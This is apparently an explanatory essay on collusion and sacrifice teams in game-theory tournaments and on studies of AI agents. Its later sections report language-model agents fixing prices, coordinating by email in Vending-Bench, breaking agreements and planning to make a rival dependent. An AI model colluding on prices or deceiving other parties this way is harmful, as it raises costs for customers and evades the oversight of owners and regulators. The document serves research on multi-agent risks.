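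Five extra people tried to get round the cap by sending in copies of the same member from different email addresses, which would have given its leader six members instead of one. The students compared the source code, found that the copies were identical and threw them out. But an author could have made the team harder to detect by writing the same behaviour in five different ways, or by making the members help their leader only most of the time. Baranski and colleagues concluded that organisers cannot in practice keep such teams out.

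A limit of one program per person makes each extra entry under a false name more valuable. In the 2005 single-entry league of 50 programs, one secret team member could have added up to 0.08 points a round to its leader's margin. That is more than twice the margin by which APavlov won the league, which was 1.2%, or less than 0.04 points a round for any plausible winning score.

The 2020 Darwin Game let anyone play, but only people whose LessWrong accounts were older than the contest announcement could make arrangements with other players. This rule makes it harder to invent a helper like Constantin Ionescu after a contest is announced. It does not stop real people from lending their names to someone else's program, as Multicore's two helpers did.

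Limits on entries also affect honest entrants. A researcher with three promising designs may have to choose between them, and if the limit is per institution, unrelated groups at one university have to share it. The Dortmund students tried to protect people who had sent only one program by entering a second copy of it.

They also considered looking for handshakes during play, but a handshake need not come at the start or in consecutive rounds. A program could signal in, say, rounds 5, 13, 31 and 480, or pick a signal at random from a long list that its partner also knows. Netzer's own signal was six moves long and included only two defections, so a referee would have had trouble telling it from ordinary play.

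### Removing members during the contest

Baranski and colleagues then looked for a format in which a member's low score would hurt its leader. They repeated the round robin many times and changed the field after each one, in three different ways:

- **Reproduction by score:** each program's share of the next generation is proportional to the points it has just earned.
- **Removal of the worst overall:** the program with the lowest running total leaves.
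- **Removal of the latest worst:** the program with the lowest score in the most recent round robin leaves, whatever it earned before. The final ranking still adds up the points from every round robin a program played.

In all three formats, a member that scores badly should disappear early, so its leader has to play on without it. The students tested this without noise on the 82 programs from their own tournament. The table gives the final places of six leaders and, for comparison, two programs with no members.

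| Program | Ordinary round robin | Reproduction by score | Worst overall leaves | Latest worst leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netzer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meister | 2 | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| MN1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Zweiundvierzig | 20 | 41 | 33 | 43 |
| He-Man | 26 | 43 | 34 | 45 |
| Young Capone | 38 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Tit-for-tat (no member) | 14 | 19 | 14 | 15 |
| evaWobeGa (no member) | 28 | 50 | 41 | 48 |

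These places come from the students' full ranking. The two removal formats appear to be swapped in a shorter table in the same document. The other four leaders dropped at most six places in any format.

Baranski and colleagues read the leaders' falls as evidence that the formats work, especially removal of the latest worst, but this is only partly convincing. A single member added at most 0.05 points a round to begin with, and evaWobeGa fell about as far as the leaders did without having a member to lose. As the weakest programs leave, a larger share of the remaining programs reciprocate, and any program that has trouble cooperating with them drops down the table. Always-cooperate rose from 58th to 44th under removal of the latest worst. To separate the effect of the changing field from that of losing a member, the students would have had to run each leader again without its member.

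MN1 rose in all three formats because its member stayed in play longer than the nine hostile members. That member cooperated with outsiders and came 59th in the ordinary tournament, whereas the hostile members finished between 71st and 81st. In Slany and Kienreich's terms, MN1 led an empire during peace. The new formats reward an author for making members peaceful, and a peaceful member adds half as much to its leader's margin as a hostile one.

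### Why an early lead survives

The students also argued that no format of this kind can remove the whole advantage. They call a format monotonic if every match earns positive points and those points can only raise a program's total. Suppose a leader competes against an identical program that has no member. No program has left yet in the first round robin, so the leader gains points from its member that the other program doesn't get, and nothing later in the tournament can take them away.

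They illustrated this with a field of five: tit-for-tat, always-cooperate, always-defect, a leader that plays tit-for-tat against outsiders, and its member. When each round robin eliminated its lowest scorer, the member went out first, but the leader kept the lead it had gained over tit-for-tat. When programs instead reproduced according to their scores, the member had almost vanished after seven generations, but by then the leader had nearly three times tit-for-tat's share of the population.

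The argument omits the points a leader loses by playing the handshake. This loss can leave the leader with a lower score than its counterpart without members, as happened to the Graz team's Godfather in 2004. The argument does show that removing members later cannot cancel the points they have already given the leader.

A format could cancel the benefit of sacrifice by discarding points, which Baranski and colleagues thought unnatural. Their first version of the removal format came close to doing this. It kept no totals, and the lowest scorer left after each round robin until about half the field had gone. The survivors then all cooperated and scored the same, so there was no lowest scorer to remove. No sacrificing members survived, and the leaders were among a large group of joint winners. The students suggested using this as a preliminary stage and starting a new round robin with the survivors,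 so that points from hostile members would not count. This looks like the best of their ideas. However, they report no trial of the full two-stage contest, and a member that reciprocated well with outsiders might still qualify.

Removal can also hurt a good program that has no team. THModGradual2, a variant of Gradual, had an average rank between third and fourth across nine of the ten runs in which the latest worst performer was removed. In the other run it finished 42nd, just behind the survivors that had settled into cooperation. Its total score had changed little, but scores near the top were so close that a small difference moved it down dozens of places.

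### The same formats with noise

The case for these rules depends on members scoring badly. Rogers and colleagues replied that their members don't score badly when there is noise, because teammates keep cooperating after accidents that ruin cooperation between other programs. They ran all three formats with their eighteen test strategies and noise of 1 in 10, and counted how often a program from the team won.

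| Format | Team of 2 | Team of 3 | Team of 4 | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary round robin | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Reproduction by score | 61% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Worst overall leaves | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Latest worst leaves | 46% | 49% | 51% | 55% |

Removing the programs with the worst overall scores made the team stronger. The running total evens out chance results, so the programs that leave are the weakest ones, which are outsiders. A team of five starts as 22% of a field of 23 and grows to 38% once ten outsiders have gone and 13 programs remain. The leader still has four members to exploit, and its matches against them are now a much larger part of its schedule, so their help counts for more in every new round robin.

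Eliminating the program with the lowest score in the latest round robin cut the larger teams' wins almost in half. Because a single round robin decides who leaves, one unlucky set of accidents can eliminate even the leader. This becomes more likely as the field shrinks, because each score then depends on only a few matches. The team of five still won 55% of these contests, while the next most successful program, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, won 20%.

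Rogers and colleagues say, without giving figures, that the team did better in all three formats when they reduced the effect of chance by repeating the round robins before each decision. If this is right, removal of the latest worst weakened the team mainly by making the result more random, which would also hurt a strong individual player. They did not publish results for the formats without a team, so it is unclear how much such a player would be hurt.

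The two groups modelled reproduction slightly differently. The Dortmund students calculated each program's share of an infinite population. Rogers and colleagues used a population of fixed size, repeatedly drew two programs at random and copied the one with the higher score, which adds more luck.

The effect of reproduction also depends on whose scores determine which programs spread. Sacrifice was advantageous on the grid that Li and colleagues simulated, where only the program with the best score in each neighbourhood spread. An organiser who wants reproduction to discourage sacrifice would need a rule under which every program's low score reduces its own share.

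### Making a thrown match worthless

In *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016), Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg study a simpler contest in which every match has a winner and a loser. Every player meets every other once, and a tournament rule, which may involve a lottery, uses the complete set of results to determine each player's chance of winning the title.

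A rule's weakness against groups of *k* is the most by which any *k* players can raise the chance that one of them wins, by fixing the matches among themselves. If *r*ᵢ(T) is player *i*'s chance under results T, the weakness is the largest possible value of

Σ [*r*ᵢ(T′) − *r*ᵢ(T)], summed over the players in the group

where T′ differs from T only in matches between members of the group. A weakness of 0 means that a group never gains by throwing a match. A weakness of 1 means that some group with no chance at all can make sure of the title.

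Giving the title to the player with the most wins does badly on this measure. If 21 players have each won ten matches and a lottery breaks the tie, any two of them have a combined chance of 2/21, or about 10%, of taking the title. If those two had reversed the result of their own match, one of them would have had eleven wins and the title, raising their combined chance by about 90 percentage points.

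An organiser will usually want a rule that at least gives the title to a player who beats everybody, a property called Condorcet consistency. Altman and Kleinberg proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule is completely safe against colluding pairs, even if it uses a lottery. Schneider and his co-authors therefore kept this guarantee and asked how small the weakness to pairs could be.

Three players are enough to show that it cannot be less than one third. Suppose Anna beats Ben, Ben beats Carl and Carl beats Anna, and the rule gives them chances *a*, *b* and *c*, which add up to 1. Each pair can then produce an unbeaten player:

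| Who throws the match | Who is then unbeaten | The pair's chance rises from | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, to Ben | Ben | *a* + *b* to 1 | *c* |
| Ben, to Carl | Carl | *b* + *c* to 1 | *a* |
| Carl, to Anna | Anna | *c* + *a* to 1 | *b* |

The three gains also add up to 1, so at least one of them is a third or more. Adding players who lose to all three doesn't help, because any chance the rule gives the newcomers makes the gains larger.

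A four-player knockout with a random draw limits what two partners can gain by throwing a match. They can profit only if they meet in the semi-final, which has a one-in-three chance of happening. If they meet in the final, one of them is certain to win the title anyway, so throwing that match gains them nothing.

A similar argument gives a limit for larger groups. Put 2*k* − 1 players in a circle, and let each beat the next *k* − 1 players and lose to the others. Any player can then form a group of *k* with the *k* − 1 players who beat them, and the group can make that player unbeaten by reversing those results. The average chance of such a group beforehand is *k*/(2*k* − 1). At least one group can therefore gain

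(*k* − 1)/(2*k* − 1)

or more. That is 1/3 for two players, 2/5 for three and 4/9 for five. For a group the size of Southampton's 2005 team it is 19/39, or 49%, and it never quite reaches one half. This is only a lower limit. Some larger groups may be able to gain more, whatever rule the organiser picks.

### What honest players would lose

An organiser can make thrown matches useless by picking one match at random and giving the title to its winner. If the match is between two members of a group, the group wins the title whichever of them loses. In any other match, the group's private arrangements make no difference. This works against groups of any size, but an unbeaten player in a field of *n* has only a 2/*n* chance of winning the title, which is 1.2% in a field of 165. Altman and Kleinberg's fully safe rule gives the same guarantee, and they conjectured that a much better one was possible.

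A random knockout is fairer to an unbeaten player, who always wins it, but can be unfair to everyone else. A player who loses to only one opponent may meet that opponent in the first round, and a plainly inferior player can win. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2019) considers a stricter standard, under which a player cannot win if some rival beats them and everybody they beat. A knockout with eight players can break this standard, because a third player may eliminate the better of the two before they meet. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (2024) compares several such standards, including one that requires the winner to come from the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it.

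The title of the 2024 work also points to an assumption in the definition of weakness, which adds the players' chances together as if the loser of a thrown match did not mind which of them won. That describes a single author with several entries, but separate players usually care more about their own success. If each player in the three-way cycle starts with a chance of one third, Anna gives up her whole chance to raise Ben's from one third to one. She benefits only if she values Ben's victory more than half as much as her own, perhaps because he has promised her a share of the prize. A rule that fails against one author's team may therefore be safe enough against strangers.

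The theory is harder to apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where a good player such as tit-for-tat wins no matches. If the program with more points won each match, a single always-defect program would beat or tie every opponent. Baranski and colleagues mention an earlier knockout version of the game in which always-defect was bound to win for this reason and cooperation could not become established. The theory also considers only matches within a group, whereas in a contest decided by total points, half of a hostile member's value comes from its matches against outsiders.

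Ranking authors by the average score of all their entries would avoid most of these drawbacks, because the tournament could still add up points and reward cooperation. But the organiser would again have to know who was behind each entry, and separate authors could still agree to help one of them win.

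## AI agents from different developers: recognition, price agreements and sacrifice

Almost every program described so far could play only the game its author wrote it for. Many AI agents now run on large language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text and which can follow written instructions. The same model can play the prisoner's dilemma, set a shop's prices or write to a competitor. Two agents from different developers have no common author and no agreed code word, because rival companies build their models. They are much closer than Southampton's programs to being separate agents with no pact, although in experiments a single research team usually writes the instructions for all of them.

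Hammond and colleagues (2025) count collusion, along with miscoordination and conflict, among the core ways a system of several AI agents can fail. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) reports their definition of collusion as undesired cooperation between agents. Two sellers that keep prices high would meet this definition even if neither recognised the other or gave anything up. In a team like Southampton's, members must also recognise their leader and accept a loss for it. Evidence that AI agents collude on prices is therefore not evidence that they would form such a team.

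### Telling a model that it faces a copy of itself

A model may play differently if told that its opponent is a copy of itself. Long and Teplica (2025) tested this in *The AI in the Mirror* with a public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round, two models receive 10 points each and decide how many to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and is split equally, so each contributed point returns 0.8 points to the giver and gives 0.8 to the other player. The giver always loses 0.2 points for each point contributed, but if both players contribute everything, each finishes the round with 16 points instead of 10.

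Long and Teplica paired OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Alibaba's Qwen3. They told some models to put collective welfare first and others to maximise their own payoff, and gave the rest only the rules. In some games they called the opponent "another AI agent", and in others they called it by the model's own name, although each model was really playing against the other company's model.

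In the first study, Long and Teplica repeated the opponent's name before every round and asked each model for its reasoning. Sonnet 4 commented on the reminders in a few games, so they worried that the reminders had made the models suspicious. The second study left out the reminders and the request for reasoning, and reworded the instructions. The table shows how much each model's average contribution changed when the opponent had the model's own name.

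| Instructions to both players | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective, first study | −2.25 | −0.44 | −1.10 | −2.83 |
| Selfish, first study | +2.98 | +3.25 | +1.96 | +2.64 |
| Collective, second study | −0.47 | −0.26 | +0.35 | −0.08 |
| Selfish, second study | +0.15 | +0.53 | −0.47 | −0.63 |

In the first study, selfish models gave a supposed copy of themselves two or three points more, but models with the collective instruction gave it less, so the results are hard to describe as favouring one's own kind. Long and Teplica suspect that the models reasoned from information about their own abilities, though the models seldom mentioned playing against themselves.

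The effect also depended heavily on the procedure. Averaged over all four models and all nine combinations of instructions, it fell from 1.8 points in the first study to 0.4 in the second. Long and Teplica call the second effect "slightly less pronounced", which understates a drop of more than three quarters. They also never gave a model the name of a *different* model as its opponent, so any model's name might have had the same effect as its own.

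None of this required the models to recognise their opponents from their moves. In the first study, the opponent's name changed the opening contributions of three of the four models by two to three points, before they had seen any moves. A third study put four real copies of one model into the same game, again either giving them the name or withholding it. Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when it had the name, and so did Qwen3 with the selfish instruction. The name should have made little difference if the models had already worked out from the play that they were facing copies, but they saw only the group's total contribution, which would make a copy very hard to identify. It is still unknown whether a language model can recognise a copy by its moves.

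Agents that exchange messages may have more evidence for recognising one another. Long and Teplica cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models could distinguish their own writing from that of other models and of people. They also cite Davidson and colleagues (2024), who asked models to pick out their own answers to a set of questions and found no consistent self-recognition.

### Three developers' models in the prisoner's dilemma

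Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each tournament had five phases, and programs that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next. Matches had a fixed chance of ending after every round, usually 10% or 25%, and never lasted more than 30 rounds. Before each move, a language model received the rules, the chance of the match ending, the moves so far and an instruction to maximise its total score. This information did not identify the opponent, so a model could recognise an opponent only by its moves.

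In the last tournament, models from three developers played against a random program and a "Bayesian" program that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using.

| Program | Copies in phase 1 | Copies in phase 5 | Share of moves that were cooperative | Chance of cooperating just after the opponent had exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 4 | 6 | 92.5% | 9.1% |
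| Bayesian | 4 | 6 | – | 3.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 4 | 5 | 95.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 4 | 3 | 95.7% | 47.3% |
| Random | 4 | 0 | – | – |

Gemini cooperated more here than in any of the other tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that it had realised its opponents could reciprocate and punish. A simpler explanation is that it had few defections to answer. By the second phase the random program held only one of the 20 places, and the other four programs hardly ever ended a run of mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat would also have cooperated more against these opponents.

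About three quarters of the sampled explanations from the OpenAI and Google models discussed the opponent's behaviour or likely strategy. But a model can conclude that it is facing tit-for-tat without recognising the opponent's developer. The cooperation rates are averages over all opponents, so they don't show whether a model treated its own copies better.

A handshake was also unlikely to be useful in these tournaments. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, so matches lasted nine or ten rounds on average, and a seven-move code word would have taken up most of one. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each set-up only once, with small models that newer ones have since replaced. Their results are good evidence that models from different developers can reciprocate with one another, but weak evidence about whether they would form teams in longer matches.

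### How language models came to keep prices high

Reciprocity helps everyone in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, but between sellers it comes at the customers' expense. Two firms with similar products face much the same dilemma, since each can gain by undercutting the other. Economists compare the prices they charge with the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge.

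Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that sellers using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method Goodman's agents used, can learn to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then gradually raised them again over several rounds. It was unclear whether this mattered in practice, because such programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

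Language models are trained before they enter a market, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, as well as its notes from the previous round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion, retaliation or a computerised rival. One version of the instructions repeated that profit was the goal, while the other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs of each version, prices settled above the competitive level, and profits with the first version were close to monopoly profits.

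To test whether concern about price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. The agent then charged substantially more than it had with its original notes. Because only the notes had changed, this is stronger evidence that they influence prices than a correlation would be. It is unclear why the models tend to avoid price wars, and Fish and colleagues could not trace the habit to anything in the training data.

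In February 2026 the same team repeated the GPT-4 experiment with GPT-5.2 and got a similar result. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Fish and colleagues describe this as about halfway between the two. That fits the median of 1.72, but the average is 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

In all these markets, both agents ran on the same developer's model. In that respect they resemble programs entered by a single author, although each agent had its own profit to maximise and both gained from the high prices. In the July 2026 incident at the AI company Hugging Face, which Clark discusses in *Import AI 472*, the agents that communicated with one another also came from one developer, OpenAI.

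### Whether a mix of models is safer

To collude without talking, sellers have to settle on the same high price and predict how the others will react to a price cut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) sets out two opposing expectations for markets with a mix of AI models. The mix should make collusion harder, because both tasks are easier when rivals make decisions in similar ways. But if one model tends to hold prices high and another tends to follow, prices could be higher in a market with both than in a market with either one alone.

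The trial-and-error pricing programs lost most of their collusion when they met new partners, which supports the first expectation. Language models may be different because they don't learn their pricing from one particular partner. A model that already treats price cuts as the start of a price war can apply that idea to any rival.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether differences between agents weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that they do, although a difference in model size alone does not. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which studied markets of more than two firms using models from different vendors, concluded that "heterogeneity as such does not reduce collusion". It also found that a single participant can determine how high or how stable prices are.

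These findings are compatible if the outcome depends mainly on which models are in the market. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared nine families of models in two-seller markets, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and values near 1 are close to monopoly pricing. The median for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was above 1, and for GPT-5 it was 0.54 under one of the two sets of instructions. Most of the open-source models priced below the competitive level, and Llama 3.1 8B sold below cost in most of its runs under the second set of instructions. A market with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 would combine models from different developers, but both tend to price high. Adding Llama 3.1 8B would probably lower prices, but only because that model prices so low.

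When Fish and colleagues had a GPT-4 agent with the profit-only instructions compete against one whose instructions mentioned undercutting, both still charged more than the competitive price. The profit-only agent charged more than its rival and earned less. But it charged less than it had against a copy of itself.

How a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as who built it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Ordinary learning algorithms mostly end up near cost there. With one exception-prone algorithm left out, 20 of 21 pairings were competitive after ten million rounds. The language-model agents had two main set-ups:

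- **Full record:** the model names one price every round, after reading the raw history of the market, including the rival's prices.
- **Summary:** every 25 or 50 rounds, the model chooses how often to charge each possible price, based on a summary of its own results.

Two agents with the full record kept prices high even in this market, while two agents with summaries drove them down to about the competitive level. To see which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues started from the full-record set-up in a milder market and changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. Asking for a range of prices instead of a single one made little difference. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

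The agents' notes changed in the same way. When the agents had the full record, 96% to 99% of the notes discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when they had a summary and could not see the rival's prices. Without those prices, an agent can't easily tell whether a rival is cooperating, so it has little to reciprocate.

Bichler and colleagues then paired an agent that had the full record with one that worked from summaries, could not see its rival's prices and revised its plan every round. The first agent set a high price, and the second learned to win the customers by charging slightly less. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win some of them back. This pattern can keep both prices above cost. In this case, adding a different kind of agent made collusion less orderly but did not restore competition.

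An agent's partner doesn't have to be a language model. One partner was a simple rule that raised its price by a step after a round with a sale and lowered it by a step after a round without one. From the third round on, the full-record agent charged the same price as the rule. Equal prices split the customers, so the rule made a sale and raised its price, and the agent followed. They reached the highest possible price in round 21 and stayed there. The outcome looks like an agreement, although the rule responded only to its own sales. This was only one run, but it resembles how two ordinary programs came to exploit ALT and TCO3 in 2005.

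Adding more sellers may protect against collusion better than using a variety of models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested markets of two to five agents, all running the same version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each group size.

| Sellers | Average number of rounds before lasting collusion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 195 |
| 3 | 208 |
| 4 | 542 |
| 5 | no collusion in any run |

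Identical agents failed to collude once there were five of them, but pairs of different agents often succeeded. Stronger models, or agents that can talk to one another, may still be able to collude in groups of five or more.

### Price agreements by email

The sellers in those experiments could communicate only through their prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, lets agents write to one another in one version of its Vending-Bench 2 benchmark. The standard version gives a model a simulated vending business to run for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can send each other emails, goods and money.

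AI agents agreed on prices in several rounds of Vending-Bench during 2026. In February, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Futurism described the result as a cartel, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites the case as an example of collusion between agents. In a later round against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to start price collusion, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. This fits the finding that a single participant can influence how others in a market behave.

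The July 2026 round is the clearest test of agents from different developers. It brought together OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was behind each machine. The agents made agreements even though they had no label identifying which rivals were the same model as themselves.

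Reece (2026) quotes an account of the round by the news site TechCrunch. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol set its own price at $2.14. This lowered its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64. If every customer had gone to the cheapest machine, Sol would have sold three times as many bottles as under an equal split and earned almost three times as much. The simulated customers may not have been so sensitive to price, but even a few extra sales would have made up for the lost cent per bottle.

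Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than Sol or Kimi K3. It names Opus 5 the winner with $11,182, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the same figure. Both articles seem to have used the model's score from the solo benchmark, which TechFeed lists as $11,181.87. For the Arena round, TechFeed puts Sol first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200.

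These agreements resemble the pact in the Darwin Game more than the codes used by Southampton and Graz. The agents negotiated openly, each expected to gain, and nothing held them to their promises. In the Darwin Game, however, people made the pact and wrote it into their programs, whereas here the agents proposed and broke the agreements themselves. The agents had more difficulty trusting each other than communicating, since a shared language was enough for them to negotiate. A lack of common signals is therefore no great obstacle to collusion between different developers' agents once they can exchange messages.

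The evidence is limited because most of it reached the public through press reports of a few simulated rounds, and Andon Labs scored the agents only on their final balance. An agent that answers to a real owner or a competition authority may behave differently. Still, a forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes similar behaviour, quoting language-model sellers that proposed minimum prices to one another, in one case to "prevent undercutting".

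### No clear case of sacrifice

None of these experiments contains a clear case of sacrifice, in which an agent accepts a lasting loss to benefit one particular agent. A few results look similar at first.

In Long and Teplica's second study, GPT-4o kept up its contributions however Sonnet 4 played, unless it was instructed to be selfish. If GPT-4o contributes all 10 of its points and Sonnet 4 contributes none, GPT-4o finishes the round with 8 points and Sonnet 4 with 18, whereas both would have 10 if neither contributed. A team member gives up points for its leader in much the same way. But GPT-4o behaved like a program that cooperates with everyone. It was generous whether or not it was told that its opponent was GPT-4o, and it usually gave slightly less to a supposed copy. In some games the researchers had also told it to put mutual benefit first.

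In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. GPT-4o mini still cooperated in about 96% of its moves, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2%. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini grew from two copies to 16. GPT-4o mini gave Gemini points by cooperating, but its explanations were about building trust in case the match continued. It also retaliated in five of the six cases where a match continued after an opponent had exploited it, whereas a Southampton member would have kept cooperating with its leader.

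Sellers can appear to sacrifice themselves too, because a firm that holds its price up lets a cheaper rival take the customers. Bichler and colleagues matched their full-record agent, a language model, with a learning algorithm called coin betting, which stayed one or two steps below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The agent kept its high price for about 200 rounds, then abandoned it, and both firms' prices fell. It had apparently held its price up to keep the market profitable for itself, and stopped when that failed.

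The auction messages come closer to deliberate sacrifice. One seller, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, announced an asking price of 79 and wrote, "Please set yours at 80 or above so I get matched." It promised that the sellers would take turns in the next batch. A seller that agreed would lose a sale on purpose, as in a rigged tender. The loss would be temporary if the other seller kept its promise, whereas a Hitman in the Graz team never got a turn as Godfather.

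According to Andon Labs, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This would have been nearer to a permanent hierarchy. The competitor would have followed orders because it needed the supplies, which is more like extortion than a member serving its leader.

The absence of sacrifice isn't surprising, because every agent had its own score and most were told to maximise it. In Goodman's experiment, a learner served its partner because it would get half the prize if the partner won. A similar test with language models could promise agents from two developers an equal share of the prize if either finished first, without telling them which entry was their partner. If one then served the other, Goodman's finding would extend to language models. Evidence of a team without a shared interest would require an agent to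 serve another even when it could win only with its own score.
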